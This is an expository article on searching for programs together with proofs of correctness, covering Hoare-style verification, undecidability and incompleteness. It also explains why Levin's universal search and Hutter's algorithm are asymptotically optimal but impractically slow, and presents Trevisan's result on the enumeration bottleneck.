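# Searching for a program together with a proof that it meets its specification: why this is possible in principle and too slow in practice

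## Specifications, programs and proofs

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of computer programs from statements of what they should do. In its strictest form, the machine must also produce a mathematical proof that the program gives an acceptable answer on every possible input. In principle, a very simple method works: the machine checks all texts in order of length and stops at the first that contains a program together with a valid proof. If such a text exists, the machine will reach it. But for anything beyond toy problems, the search would outlast any computer anyone could build. Leonid Levin, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber have each worked out refinements. Schmidhuber's is a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement.

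Understanding how the method works and why it is slow requires a few ideas from logic and computer science. One small problem is enough to introduce them.

### One problem, two programs

The problem is the integer square root: for a natural number n, output the largest natural number r whose square is at most n. For n = 17 the answer is 4, because 4² = 16 and 5² = 25. A specification is an exact statement, in a formal language, of which outputs are acceptable for each input. Norvell (2012), in *Invariants*, a set of lecture slides for engineers, specifies the integer square root in one line:

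r² ≤ n < (r + 1)²

Nothing in this line tells a machine how to find r. The obvious program counts upward until the next square is too big:

```
r := 0
while (r + 1)² ≤ n:
    r := r + 1
output r
```

A better one keeps two bounds around the answer and repeatedly halves the gap between them:

```
low := 0;  high := n + 1
while high > low + 1:
    mid := (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if mid² ≤ n then low := mid else high := mid
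output low
```

For n = 17, the bisecting program starts with the bounds 0 and 18, narrows them to 0 and 9, 4 and 9, 4 and 6, and finally 4 and 5, and outputs 4. This takes four rounds, the same as the counting program. On larger inputs the bisecting program needs fewer rounds. For n = 10¹², Norvell puts it at about 40 and the counting program at about a million.

The bisecting program can be proved correct with an invariant, a condition that holds before the loop starts and that every round preserves. Here the invariant is low² ≤ n < high². It holds at the start, since 0 ≤ n < (n + 1)². In each round the program compares mid² with n. If mid² ≤ n, replacing low with mid preserves the invariant; otherwise n < mid², and replacing high with mid preserves it. When the loop stops, high equals low + 1, so the invariant becomes low² ≤ n < (low + 1)², which is the specification with low as the output.

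The proof must still show that the loop stops. While high is at least low + 2, mid lies strictly between them, so the gap high − low shrinks in every round. The gap is a whole number that starts at n + 1 and never falls below 1, so it can't shrink forever. An article in Communications of the ACM adds that, for the closely related search in a sorted table, the logarithm of the gap bounds the number of rounds left, so the same kind of argument also proves that the search is fast.

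Mu (2024), in *Practicals 8*, a set of worked exercises, derives the same program and observes that its correctness does not depend on larger numbers having larger squares. One needs that fact instead to show that the formula picks out the largest candidate, because (r + 1)² > n rules out bigger candidates only if later squares are bigger still. The proof therefore shows that the program satisfies the formula, but not that the formula captures what somebody wanted.

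### Halting, testing and proving

A program is partially correct if every output it gives meets the specification. It is totally correct if it also halts on every input. A program that loops forever on every input is partially correct for any specification, because it gives no outputs, so partial correctness alone is a weak requirement.

One of the founding papers of the field, Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), gives axioms and inference rules for reasoning about programs and uses them in a twelve-line formal proof about division by repeated subtraction. The program divides x by y, and the theorem is that at the end x = r + y × q, with the remainder r smaller than y. The theorem places no condition on the inputs, but when y = 0 the program subtracts zero forever. The proof contains no mistake; as Hoare noted, his rules give no basis for proving that a program terminates.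 Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967) had already included termination among the things to prove, and Manna and Pnueli's *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs* later extended Hoare's method to establish correctness and termination together. The basic idea is older than these papers, and Leroy's *How can we reason about software?* (2021) begins its history with a 1949 paper by Alan Turing.

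Most programmers test their programs instead of proving them correct. They run a program on chosen inputs and check the results, which can miss errors. Suppose someone writes high := n in the first line of the bisecting program, where it should be high := n + 1. The altered program is wrong only for n = 1, where it outputs 0. Testing it on a million large numbers would not reveal the error, but anyone attempting the proof would get stuck at the first step, because n < n² is false for n = 1.

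Tests also don't always determine which program the user intended. The tutorial *Program Synthesis Explained* (2015) gives an example with two inputs, x and y, and two test cases, (0, 0) and (1, 0). The user wants √(x + y), but √x + y and x + y also pass both tests. On (4, 5), the three functions give 3, 7 and 9. If the number of inputs is finite, testing all of them would amount to a proof, but a 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years.

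A proof holds only for a machine that satisfies its axioms. The argument above relies on n + 1 always being bigger than n. Real hardware has a largest representable number, and Hoare listed several conventions for what happens beyond it. Under one of them, the count wraps around to zero. If the bisecting program is given the largest representable n under that convention, high starts at 0, the loop never runs, and the output is 0.

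### Checking a proof and finding one

The proof of the bisecting program was in ordinary English, so a human reader has to check it. To let a machine check proofs instead, we write them in a formal system, which consists of axioms and inference rules. A proof in such a system is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that the definition of a formal system requires a mechanical test for whether a formula is an axiom and another for whether a rule has been applied properly. A proof checker is a program that applies these tests line by line to decide whether a given text is a valid proof, and it always finishes.

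The set of axioms can be infinite. Hoare's rule for assignments, for example, is a pattern that covers infinitely many axioms. Under this rule, a condition that holds of x after x := f must have held of f beforehand. Checking whether a line fits the pattern only requires substituting one piece of text for another and comparing.

The search looks for a provably correct program, meaning a program for which the chosen formal system contains a proof that it halts and meets the specification on every input.

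Finding such a proof is different from checking one. Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing a test for being a proof, which these systems have, with a test for being a theorem, which reasonably strong systems usually lack. A checker is given a finite text, but a program searching for a proof starts with only the statement, and there is no computable limit on how long the shortest proof might be. If there were, a machine could compute the limit, check every text up to that length, and so determine whether any statement has a proof. Logicians have shown that no machine can do this for systems that contain elementary arithmetic.

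In practice people supply the missing ideas. Norvell gets the bisecting invariant by replacing r + 1 in the specification with a new variable, a step that looks easy in hindsight. Marché's *Integer square root* gives two programs for Why3, a tool that turns annotated programs into logical formulas and passes them to automatic provers. The counting program has three invariants and a quantity that decreases on each iteration. The other program, in the style of Newton's method, needs five invariants, and Marché also wrote out a chain of intermediate inequalities as hints.

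### Decidable, semi-decidable, computable, feasible

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) gives "computable" and "decidable" as synonyms, as is common, but it helps to reserve "computable" for functions and "decidable" for yes-or-no questions.

| Notion | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable | Some program always halts with the right yes or no | Is this text a valid proof? |
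| Semi-decidable | Some program halts with "yes" whenever the answer is yes, but may run forever when it is no | Does this statement have a proof? |
| Computable | Some program halts with the right output on every input | The integer square root function |
| Feasible | Achievable with time and hardware that could actually exist | The integer square root of 10¹², by bisection |

Provability is semi-decidable because a machine can list all texts and run the proof checker on each. The machine will eventually find a proof if the statement has one, and otherwise it will run forever.

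The standard example of a question that is semi-decidable but not decidable is whether a given program halts on a given input. If the program halts, running it for long enough will show this. But Turing showed that no program answers the question correctly in every case. If such a program H existed, one could use it to write a program D that takes the text of a program p, checks whether p halts when given its own text, then loops if p would halt and halts if p would loop. Given its own text, D would halt exactly if it doesn't halt, so H cannot exist. Not all hard cases are artificial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computability describes a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and halts if it finds one. For more than three centuries, nobody knew whether such a search would ever end, until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem.

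Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends the undecidability of halting to program behaviour in general. If a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, given a program *a* and an input *i*, we can write a new program that runs *a* on *i*, discards the result, and then computes the integer square root of its own input by bisection. The new program meets the integer square root specification exactly if *a* halts on *i*. A method for deciding which programs compute integer square roots could therefore be used to decide halting.

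Correctness is harder to decide than halting, because it isn't even semi-decidable. We can instead write a program that, on input n, runs a on i for n steps, outputs the correct root if a has not halted by then, and otherwise loops forever. This program is correct on every input exactly if a never halts on i. A method that eventually accepted every correct program, and no incorrect one, would therefore detect every case of non-halting. Combined with simply running a on i, which detects every case of halting, it would decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

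This is why the search is for *provably* correct programs. A machine can list these by listing proofs, but it cannot list exactly the correct programs. So in any formal system that proves only true statements, some correct program has no proof of its correctness. Such a program may still compute the same function as one that has a proof, like the bisecting program.

The general result behind this is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem: in any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, there are statements the system can neither prove nor disprove. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel constructed a sentence G for which the system proves that G holds exactly if G has no proof in the system. If G had a proof, the system could check that proof and so prove that G is provable. It could then prove the negation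 of G as well, which would make it inconsistent. Showing that the system can't disprove G requires a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for that assumption in 1936 by using a modified sentence.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no such system can prove its own consistency. The system can reproduce the argument just given, and so prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which the first theorem rules out. Löb's theorem, a related result, limits what a system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs.

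Both theorems are about particular systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Gödel stresses that any statement one system cannot prove is provable in another, if only because one can add it as an axiom. Some weaker systems, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, are complete and decidable. That arithmetic is not generally enough for a specification that involves multiplication, such as the square root's.

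### What an asymptotic statement leaves out

None of these theorems is about running time. A computable function may have no feasible program, and even if it has one, it may also have many infeasible ones. For a number with 200 binary digits, the counting program takes up to 2¹⁰⁰ rounds, or about forty trillion years at a billion rounds a second, while the bisecting program takes about 200 rounds.

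Computer scientists usually compare programs by how their running time grows. A running time f(n) is O(g(n)) if there are fixed numbers c and n₀ such that f(n) ≤ c × g(n) for every n ≥ n₀. Counted in rounds, the counting program is O(√n) and the bisecting program is O(log n). Such statements are asymptotic, meaning that they describe running time as the input grows without limit. They don't cover inputs below n₀ or specify the size of c. A bisecting program that first counts to 10¹⁰⁰ unnecessarily is still O(log n), although it would produce no output within a human lifetime. A hidden constant is an amount of time, like that spent counting here, that does not grow with the input and is therefore left out of the statement, however large it is.

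The omission matters little for everyday algorithms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computability notes that naturally occurring problems with polynomial-time solutions tend to have small constants and exponents of at most 2. A program that takes 17n steps can handle an input of size a billion in under a minute, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps may not finish within a human lifetime on an input of size 100. But the entry also notes that some problems need n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which is polynomial but hopeless in practice. Good asymptotics tend to mean a usable program for the kinds of algorithms people usually write, but an algorithm whose hidden constant covers a search through all possible programs and proofs is very different from those.

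## The basic search, and what it guarantees

The search takes a specification S and a formal system, and goes through every text that one can write in the system's alphabet:

```
for length = 1, 2, 3, ...:
    for each text t of that length, in alphabetical order:
        if the proof checker accepts t as a proof
           and the last line of t is "program p halts on every input and meets S":
            output p and stop
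```

The line in quotation marks stands for a formula: for every input x there is an output y such that p, run on x, halts with output y, and S accepts y for x. The formal system must therefore be able to express "p halts on x with output y". Elementary arithmetic is enough, because a single number can encode the whole record of a finished computation, and arithmetic can express that each step follows from the one before. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter (2002) requires the same of his formal system. One part of his algorithm is a loop much like this one, except that it keeps collecting programs instead of stopping at the first.

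The program p appears inside the formula, so the search never lists programs separately and never runs any of them. A machine that listed programs and looked for a proof about each one before moving on would get stuck forever on the first program that has no proof of correctness. The basic search avoids this because the checker finishes on every text. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) likewise describes Hutter's main idea as a search through all proofs rather than all programs.

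### Why the search works

The search comes with two guarantees. Any program it returns is correct, and if a provably correct program exists, it returns one.

Any program the search returns meets S if the formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. The search is guaranteed to succeed if a machine can list all the texts, the checker always finishes, and some text is a proof that some program meets S. If that proof has length L and the alphabet has k symbols, there are k^L texts of length L and finitely many shorter ones. The machine spends a finite time on each, so it eventually reaches the proof, unless it has already stopped at another proof that a program meets S.

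The search can fail if any of these premises is false. The machine must list the texts in a suitable order, because in dictionary order it would go through a, aa, aaa and so on, and never reach b. Proofs must also be finite. Logicians have studied systems with a rule that infers "every natural number has property P" from the infinitely many premises P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on. Such a system can prove every true statement of arithmetic, but a proof that uses the rule is infinitely long, so no machine could finish writing it down.

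A system whose axioms are all the true statements of arithmetic shows why checking has to be decidable. It is sound, and every correct program has a one-line proof in it, but no machine can tell which statements are axioms, since such a machine could decide the halting problem. A less serious failure is a checker that accepts every valid proof but may run forever on an invalid one. We can still search with such a checker by running it for one step on the first text, then for two steps on each of the first two texts, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. John McCarthy's *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956) uses this kind of interleaving to find an input on which a given machine produces a given output, when the machine may run forever on some inputs.

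If the proof system is unsound, the search may return a wrong program. In the extreme case, the system is inconsistent and proves every statement, so the search halts on every specification S and may return a program unrelated to S.

Even a consistent proof system can prove that a faulty program is correct. One example is ordinary arithmetic with the added false axiom that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent. This system is consistent, because if the axiom led to a contradiction, arithmetic could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Suppose a program first searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and, after finding one, computes the integer square root by bisection. The system proves that this program halts on every input with the right answer. In reality the program searches forever, so a search through the system's proofs could return a program that never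 outputs anything.

The system can't prove its own soundness. Suppose it proved that every program returned by the search meets its specification. For a specification that no output satisfies, it would then prove that the search returns nothing, and so that at least one statement has no proof. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, the system would have proved its own consistency. Hutter credits Peter van Emde Boas with pointing out the corresponding limit for Hutter's own algorithm, which can be proved correct, but not within the system being searched. The system does prove that each individual program returned by the basic search meets its specification, but anyone who relies on that proof has to trust the axioms on other grounds.

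If no provably correct program exists, the search runs forever without reporting failure. One can also search in parallel for a proof that no program meets S, and stop when either search succeeds. This ends the search in some of these cases, but not all.

### Why Rice's theorem does not rule it out

By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program computes integer square roots. The basic search doesn't have to, because it stops once it finds a proof that one program computes them, without deciding whether the others do.

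The search passes over some correct programs, including square-root programs whose correctness the system can't prove. This doesn't matter as long as another program for the same task, such as the bisecting one, has a proof.

*What good is halting prob?* (Dewar, 1995), a message to an online discussion group, made a similar point about checking programs that people have written. Dewar described a checker that goes through all proofs until it finds one that the program is correct or incorrect, and that runs forever if no such proof exists. Programmers would have to write programs that the checker can handle, and might have to throw away some correct ones. Dewar did not think this a great loss, since he considered a correct program "a dubious beast" if its author can't convince anyone else that it is correct.

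The search has an easier task than Dewar's checker because it can return any program that meets the specification, while the checker must handle whatever program it is given. Undecidability is a problem for the search only when no correct program exists or when none of the correct programs has a proof.

### Four specifications

The following table assumes a sound formal system that includes elementary arithmetic.

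| Specification | Does a correct program exist? | Does a provably correct program exist? | Does the search halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output the integer square root of n | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output 1 if program *a* halts on input *i*, otherwise 0 | No | No | No |
| Output 1 if Goldbach's conjecture is true, otherwise 0 | Yes | Only if the system proves or refutes the conjecture | Only in that case |
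| Output 1 if this formal system is consistent, otherwise 0 | Yes | No | No |

For the integer square root, we already have a proof that the bisecting program works. That proof has some finite length when written in the formal system, so the search halts by the time it has checked all texts of that length. The search may well return a different program that has a shorter proof.

The same reasoning covers many other specifications. Suppose a machine can test by direct calculation whether an output is acceptable for an input. Then a program can try 0, 1, 2 and so on as outputs until one passes the test. This program is correct as long as every input has an acceptable output, so if the system can prove that every input has one, a provably correct program exists. Conversely, a proof that some program meets the specification also shows that every input has an acceptable output. For these specifications,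 the search therefore halts exactly when the system can prove that every input has an acceptable output.

The halting specification is different. Its input is a program *a* together with an input *i*, and the system can easily prove that there is always an acceptable output, since *a* either halts on *i* or doesn't. But no machine can test in every case whether 0 is the right output, so trying the outputs in turn doesn't work. Turing showed that no program meets the specification. A sound system therefore can't prove that one does, and the search runs forever. The second search, for a proof that no such program exists, would halt, because Turing's argument can be written as a formal proof.

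Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The specification doesn't depend on the input, so we need to consider only two programs, one that always outputs 1 and one that always outputs 0. One of them is correct, even if nobody knows which. Dewar made the same observation about any single instance of the halting problem, for which either "return True" or "return False" is correct.

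The search can return the program that outputs 1 only if it finds a proof of the conjecture, and the program that outputs 0 only if it finds a refutation. Returning a more complicated program would also require a proof or refutation. Suppose the system proves that some program p meets the specification, and p outputs 1 when run on the input 0. The record of that run is easy to turn into a proof that p outputs 1. Together with the proof that p is correct, this gives a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

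If the conjecture is false, the search is certain to halt, because some even number is a counterexample and checking all the pairs of smaller primes would prove it. So the search runs forever only if the conjecture is true and the system can't prove it.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the distribution of primes, gives a specification of the same form. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's language model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and the Lean community confirmed it the next day. On this account, the program that always outputs 1 is now known to be provably correct for the Riemann version of the specification. It was provably correct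 before the announcement too, since the proof was already among the texts that the search would eventually reach. But the proof has about 17 million lines, and IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* puts it at roughly 239 million bytes. Unless a much shorter proof exists, a blind search would have to go through all the texts up to roughly that size.

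The specification about consistency is different, because here we can show that the search will fail. Call the formal system F. Since F is sound, it is consistent, and the program that always outputs 1 is correct. The argument that F can't prove this has four steps:

1. Suppose F contains a proof that the program "output 1" meets the specification.
2. F can also prove that this program outputs 1, simply by following its run.
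3. According to the specification, 1 is acceptable only if F is consistent. Combining the two proofs, F proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that contains enough arithmetic can't do this. So F contains no such proof.

The same argument applies to any other program that outputs 1, however complicated, because F can also prove what that program outputs. If F could prove that a program outputting 0 meets the specification, it could also prove that F is inconsistent. That statement is false, so F cannot prove it if F is sound. The search therefore never ends, even though a one-line program meets the specification.

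We call that program correct because we believe F is consistent, which F can't prove. A stronger system might be able to. Standard set theory, for instance, proves that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, so a search through set theory's proofs would return a correct program for the specification about arithmetic, though not for the one about set theory. Whether a program can be proved correct therefore depends on the formal system, even though whether it is correct does not.

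### Adding a time bound

None of these specifications limits running time, so the search will accept a very slow program. It may tend to find slow programs first, because simple methods often have short proofs. Marché's counting program, for example, needed fewer invariants than his faster one. The program that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on as outputs is even easier to prove correct, once we know that an acceptable output always exists. For square roots, it is about as slow as the counting program. To find a factor of a large number, it would try the possible factors one at a time.

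The obvious remedy is to write a time bound, a limit on the number of steps for each input, into the specification. For the integer square root, we could require that for every n, the program halts within 1,000 × d³ steps, where d is the number of binary digits of n, and that its output meets the original specification. The bisecting program takes about d rounds. Each round squares a number of about d digits, which takes about d² steps by the method taught in schools, so the program can meet a bound of this form. The counting program can't, because its running time grows exponentially with d. A sound system therefore contains no proof that the counting program meets the bound, so the search never returns it.

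The bound should include a specific number, such as the 1,000 here, because a specification that required only O(d³) running time would still allow a program with an enormous constant factor.

Someone also has to choose the time bound, and if it is too strict, there may be no program to find. Hutter gives the example of multiplying two n × n matrices. The standard method takes fewer than 2n³ arithmetic operations, and one by Volker Strassen takes at most c × n^2.81 for some constant c. Hutter noted that it was not known whether any method needs only on the order of n² log n. If we put such a bound into the specification, with a definite constant, the search would halt if some method provably meets the specification, and run forever otherwise. While it was running, we couldn't tell whether it would never halt or just needed more time. Hutter's algorithm avoids this choice by looking for programs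 with any provable time bound and comparing them.

The earlier example of a consistent system that proves a false statement about a program depended on a program that never halts. If the specification sets an explicit time bound and a machine can test the outputs by calculation, every incorrect program fails on some particular input within a known number of steps. The system can prove this failure by following the run, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved the program correct. For specifications like this, we can therefore trust what the search returns as long as the system is consistent.

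A bound in the specification applies only to the program that the search returns, and does not limit how long the search takes.

### From Church's problem to discussions of AI

The question of whether a machine could construct a system from its specification goes back at least to 1957, when the logician Alonzo Church raised it at a summer institute in a paper later published as *Applications of recursive arithmetic to the problem of circuit synthesis* (1960). *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (Drucker and Rabinovich, 2025) quotes the passage in which Church asks for a way to turn a requirement, stated in a suitable logical system, into equations that represent a circuit satisfying it, "or alternatively, to determine that there is no such circuit".

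The basic search doesn't provide that alternative, and no method could for specifications that can use arithmetic freely. For any program *a* and input *i*, we can write a specification that accepts the output 0 on input *n* if *a* has not halted on *i* within *n* steps, and accepts no output otherwise. Some program meets this specification if and only if *a* never halts on *i*. A method that always determined whether a suitable program exists would therefore solve the halting problem.

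J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved a restricted form of Church's problem in 1969. In their version, the input is an endless sequence of bits, and the machine must output a bit for each input bit before it receives the next one. The specification language can refer to moments in time, their order and sets of moments, but it can't express multiplication. Their method turns a specification into a game in which one player supplies the input bits and the other supplies the output bits. If the second player has a winning strategy, the method converts it into a machine that meets the specification. If not, no such machine exists. The method always finishes, and it doesn't search through proofs. Drucker and Rabinovich point out that Church had not limited his question to machines with finitely many states, and they extend the result to some infinite-state systems.

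McCarthy had thought about enumeration even earlier, in a paper he wrote in the summer of 1952. He called a problem well-defined if a test can confirm a correct solution in finitely many steps, and he observed that by trying all the candidates, a machine can solve any such problem that has a solution. He compared this to looking for a proof of a conjecture by searching all possible English essays. In a 1982 commentary on the paper, he recalled that the idea hadn't seemed promising even in 1952, and that he had spent most of his time on methods that use knowledge of facts.

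Informal versions of the search are still common. The blog post *program synthesis* (2025) suggests enumerating programs until one is correct, and notes that a specification can include a limit such as 100 steps or 100 bytes of memory. In discussions of AI, people sometimes use the idea to argue that a machine needs only enough time, not insight, to solve an exactly stated problem. Others reply that no algorithm can take an arbitrary exact specification and be sure of finishing with a program that meets it. The halting specification shows that they are right, but this doesn't refute the original claim if it is limited to problems for which a provably correct program exists.

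Some of these informal versions leave out proofs. The machine runs each program for a limited number of steps on a set of test problems and keeps one that solves them all. This needs no formal system, but it shows only that the program solves those particular problems.

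## Levin's universal search: checking answers instead of programs

The basic search needs proofs because it looks for a program that is right on every input. Often we want the answer for only one input. If a machine can check that answer, the program that produced it doesn't have to be correct in general. To find the integer square root of 17, for example, we can run arbitrary programs and test whether each output r satisfies r² ≤ 17 < (r + 1)². The output 4 passes, even if it comes from a program that prints 4 for every input.

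Levin (1973), in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, stated that every search problem has an algorithm that solves it in optimal time, up to a constant factor and an added term polynomial in the length of the input. A search problem, in his sense, asks for a y that has a given relation to an input x, where the length of y is at most polynomial in the length of x and a program can test the relation in polynomial time. Examples include finding a factor of a large number, which a single division can check, and finding a proof of limited length, which a proof checker can test.

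The paper is two journal pages long and contains no proof of this. Lipton, in *Levin’s Great Discoveries* (2011), cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's remark that Vladimir Sazonov eventually worked out a proof. Schmidhuber writes in *The New AI* only that the method now known as Levin search, or universal search, "may be the algorithm Levin was referring to". Levin has since described the method himself.

### Sharing time among all programs

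Suppose we have two programs for a problem and don't know which is faster. Hutter's guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* suggests running both at half speed and stopping when either gives the answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster program alone. Universal search runs all programs at once in the same way. Infinitely many programs can't have equal shares of the time, so each program p gets a fraction 2^(−l(p)) of it, where l(p) is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time, and an 11-bit program gets half of that.

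The shares must add up to at most 1. There are 2^l strings of l bits, so if every string were a program, the programs of any one length would already take up all the time. The usual remedy is a prefix-free code, in which no program is the beginning of another. The numbers whose binary expansion starts with "0." followed by the bits of a program p fill an interval of length 2^(−l(p)) between 0 and 1. In a prefix-free code these intervals don't overlap, so their lengths, which are the shares, add up to at most 1.

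Now suppose that p needs t steps to produce an acceptable answer, including the steps that check it. By the time the machine has done 2^l(p) × t steps in total, p has had its t steps. The search may stop earlier, if another program's answer passes first. So for every program p that finds an acceptable answer,

search time ≤ 2^l(p) × t

Nobody has to know p in advance. Its length doesn't depend on the input, so 2^l(p) is a constant factor, and the search is asymptotically optimal.

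A real machine can't run infinitely many programs at once. Schaul and Schmidhuber (2010), in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, give a version that works in phases, which with the checking time included looks like this:

```
for phase = 1, 2, 3, ...:
    for each program p with l(p) ≤ phase:
        run p and check its output, for at most 2^(phase − l(p)) steps
        if the output passes: output it and stop
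```

Because the shares add up to at most 1, phase i takes at most 2^i steps. The program p succeeds in the first phase i for which 2^(i − l(p)) is at least t, and for that phase 2^i is less than 2 × 2^l(p) × t. All the phases through phase i take fewer than 2^(i+1) steps, so the total is below 4 × 2^l(p) × t. Restarting every program in every phase therefore adds little to the running time. Ray Solomonoff's calculation, which *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* reproduces, has a 2 in place of the 4 because it assumes that p uses exactly its allowance in the last phase.

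Hutter also discusses an even simpler schedule, by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. It numbers the programs and runs them one step at a time in the order

1 2 1 3 1 2 1 4 1 2 1 3 1 2 1 5 ...

Program 1 takes every second turn, program 2 takes every second remaining turn, and so on. Program k gets its first turn at position 2^(k−1) and another every 2^k positions after that, so it completes t steps by turn 2^k × t − 2^(k−1). If program 3 needs 10 steps, it finishes at turn 76.

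The exponent is the program's place in the list, which can be far larger than its length. A 40-bit program may be around the trillionth in the list, which makes the factor 2 to the power of a trillion. Hutter pointed out that the simple schedule is asymptotically no worse than the phased search, because the phased search is itself a program in the list. If the phased search has number m, the simple schedule is at most about 2^m times slower. But 2^m is also large, and Hutter recommends the phased version in practice.

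### The size of the factor

The table shows the bound 2^l(p) × t for a program that needs one millisecond to find and check an answer.

| Length of the program | Factor | Bound on the search time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits (5 bytes) | about 10¹² | 35 years |
| 50 bits | about 10¹⁵ | 36,000 years |
| 80 bits (10 bytes) | about 10²⁴ | 4 × 10¹³ years |
| 200 bits (25 bytes) | about 10⁶⁰ | 5 × 10⁴⁹ years |

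Useful programs in ordinary languages are rarely this short. The bisecting program for square roots given earlier has about 140 characters. A more compact encoding would shorten it, but each remaining bit would still double the bound.

For any input, one candidate program just prints the right answer, and it is only slightly longer than the answer. Universal search is therefore never much slower than trying all possible answers in order of length. It is faster when a short, fast program computes a long answer.

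Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, describes this as a search in order of a quantity he calls Kt. The Kt of an answer is the smallest value of l(p) + log₂ t over programs p that produce it, with t again including the check. A long proof that follows a regular pattern can have a low Kt and be much easier to find than some short proofs. Kt also measures the difficulty of a single case, such as finding a proof of Fermat's last theorem, rather than of proving theorems in general.

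Levin recalls that Andrei Kolmogorov, his teacher, was "not impressed" with this notion of optimality and found it too abstract. Kolmogorov was more interested in a remark that every search problem can be reduced to the problem of filling a grid with tiles, and thought Levin should publish that instead. Levin delayed, hoping to extend the result to better-known problems. Then he got into trouble with the Soviet authorities, and friends advised him to publish while he still could. Kolmogorov agreed to let him include the optimal search. The part Kolmogorov preferred became famous as the theory of NP-completeness, which Stephen Cook had developed independently in North America.

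### An explicit algorithm that is fast if P equals NP

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program decides in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Whether the two classes are equal is the best-known open question in computer science.

Satisfiability is the standard example of a problem in NP. Given a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", we want to know whether some assignment of values makes it true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula.

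If P equals NP, some program decides satisfiability in polynomial time, and we can use it to find satisfying assignments. We set the first variable to true and check whether the formula is still satisfiable. If it isn't, we set the variable to false. Then we do the same for each remaining variable in turn. If p is the program that does this, universal search takes at most 2^l(p) times as long as p, so it also runs in polynomial time on satisfiable formulas.

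We can write down universal search without knowing p, or even whether p exists. Chen and Flum, in *On Optimal Inverters*, credit Yuri Gurevich with the statement that P equals NP if and only if universal search runs in polynomial time on satisfiable formulas. Whether P equals NP is therefore a question about the running time of one known algorithm.

This doesn't give us a usable solver. If the shortest polynomial-time program has 1,000 bits, the factor is about 10³⁰¹. Universal search also never halts on an unsatisfiable formula. If we knew a polynomial bound on its time for satisfiable formulas, we could stop it at that bound and answer "unsatisfiable". Chen and Flum prove one direction of the equivalence this way. But the bound depends on the length and speed of p, which we don't know.

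Universal search is optimal only for finding a satisfying assignment, and recognising that one exists can be easier. For any whole number n above 1, there is a formula whose satisfying assignments encode the prime factors of n. Every such n has prime factors, so a program that recognises formulas of this form can immediately answer "satisfiable", while finding an assignment means factoring n. Chen and Flum prove that universal search is not optimal for recognising satisfiable formulas, assuming that some problem outside P has quickly checkable certificates for both "yes" and "no".

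### Trevisan's result on program length

Is the exponential factor unavoidable, or just a weakness of Levin's method? Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, who credits the question to Charles Rackoff, gave an answer for satisfiability. He considered an algorithm S with the following property. Whenever any program A finds a satisfying assignment for a formula of length n in t steps, S finds one for the same formula in at most

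t × (a polynomial in n) × (a polynomial in the length of A)

steps. The polynomials have to be the same for all programs and formulas. Trevisan proved that if such an S exists, then P equals NP.

The proof takes any satisfiable formula φ and constructs a program with a satisfying assignment for φ written into its text. The program prints that assignment when given φ and does an exhaustive search when given any other formula. It is about as long as φ and runs in linear time on φ, so S must also solve φ in polynomial time. This holds for every satisfiable φ, so S, stopped at the polynomial bound, decides satisfiability. Conversely, if P equals NP, a polynomial-time solver for satisfiability is such an S. Removing the exponential dependence in this sense is therefore exactly as hard as proving that P equals NP. Trevisan notes that a similar argument applies to Hutter's algorithm.

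Trevisan's theorem concerns only polynomial dependence, but the same construction also applies to smaller improvements. If the factor were 2^√l instead of 2^l, it would give a method for satisfiability that takes roughly 2^(c√n) steps for some constant c, and nobody knows a method that fast. In his comments on Trevisan's paper, Oded Goldreich wrote that he had always felt the slowdown from the enumeration was unavoidable. He considered it secondary, though, because most people would think Levin's theorem plainly false before seeing the proof.

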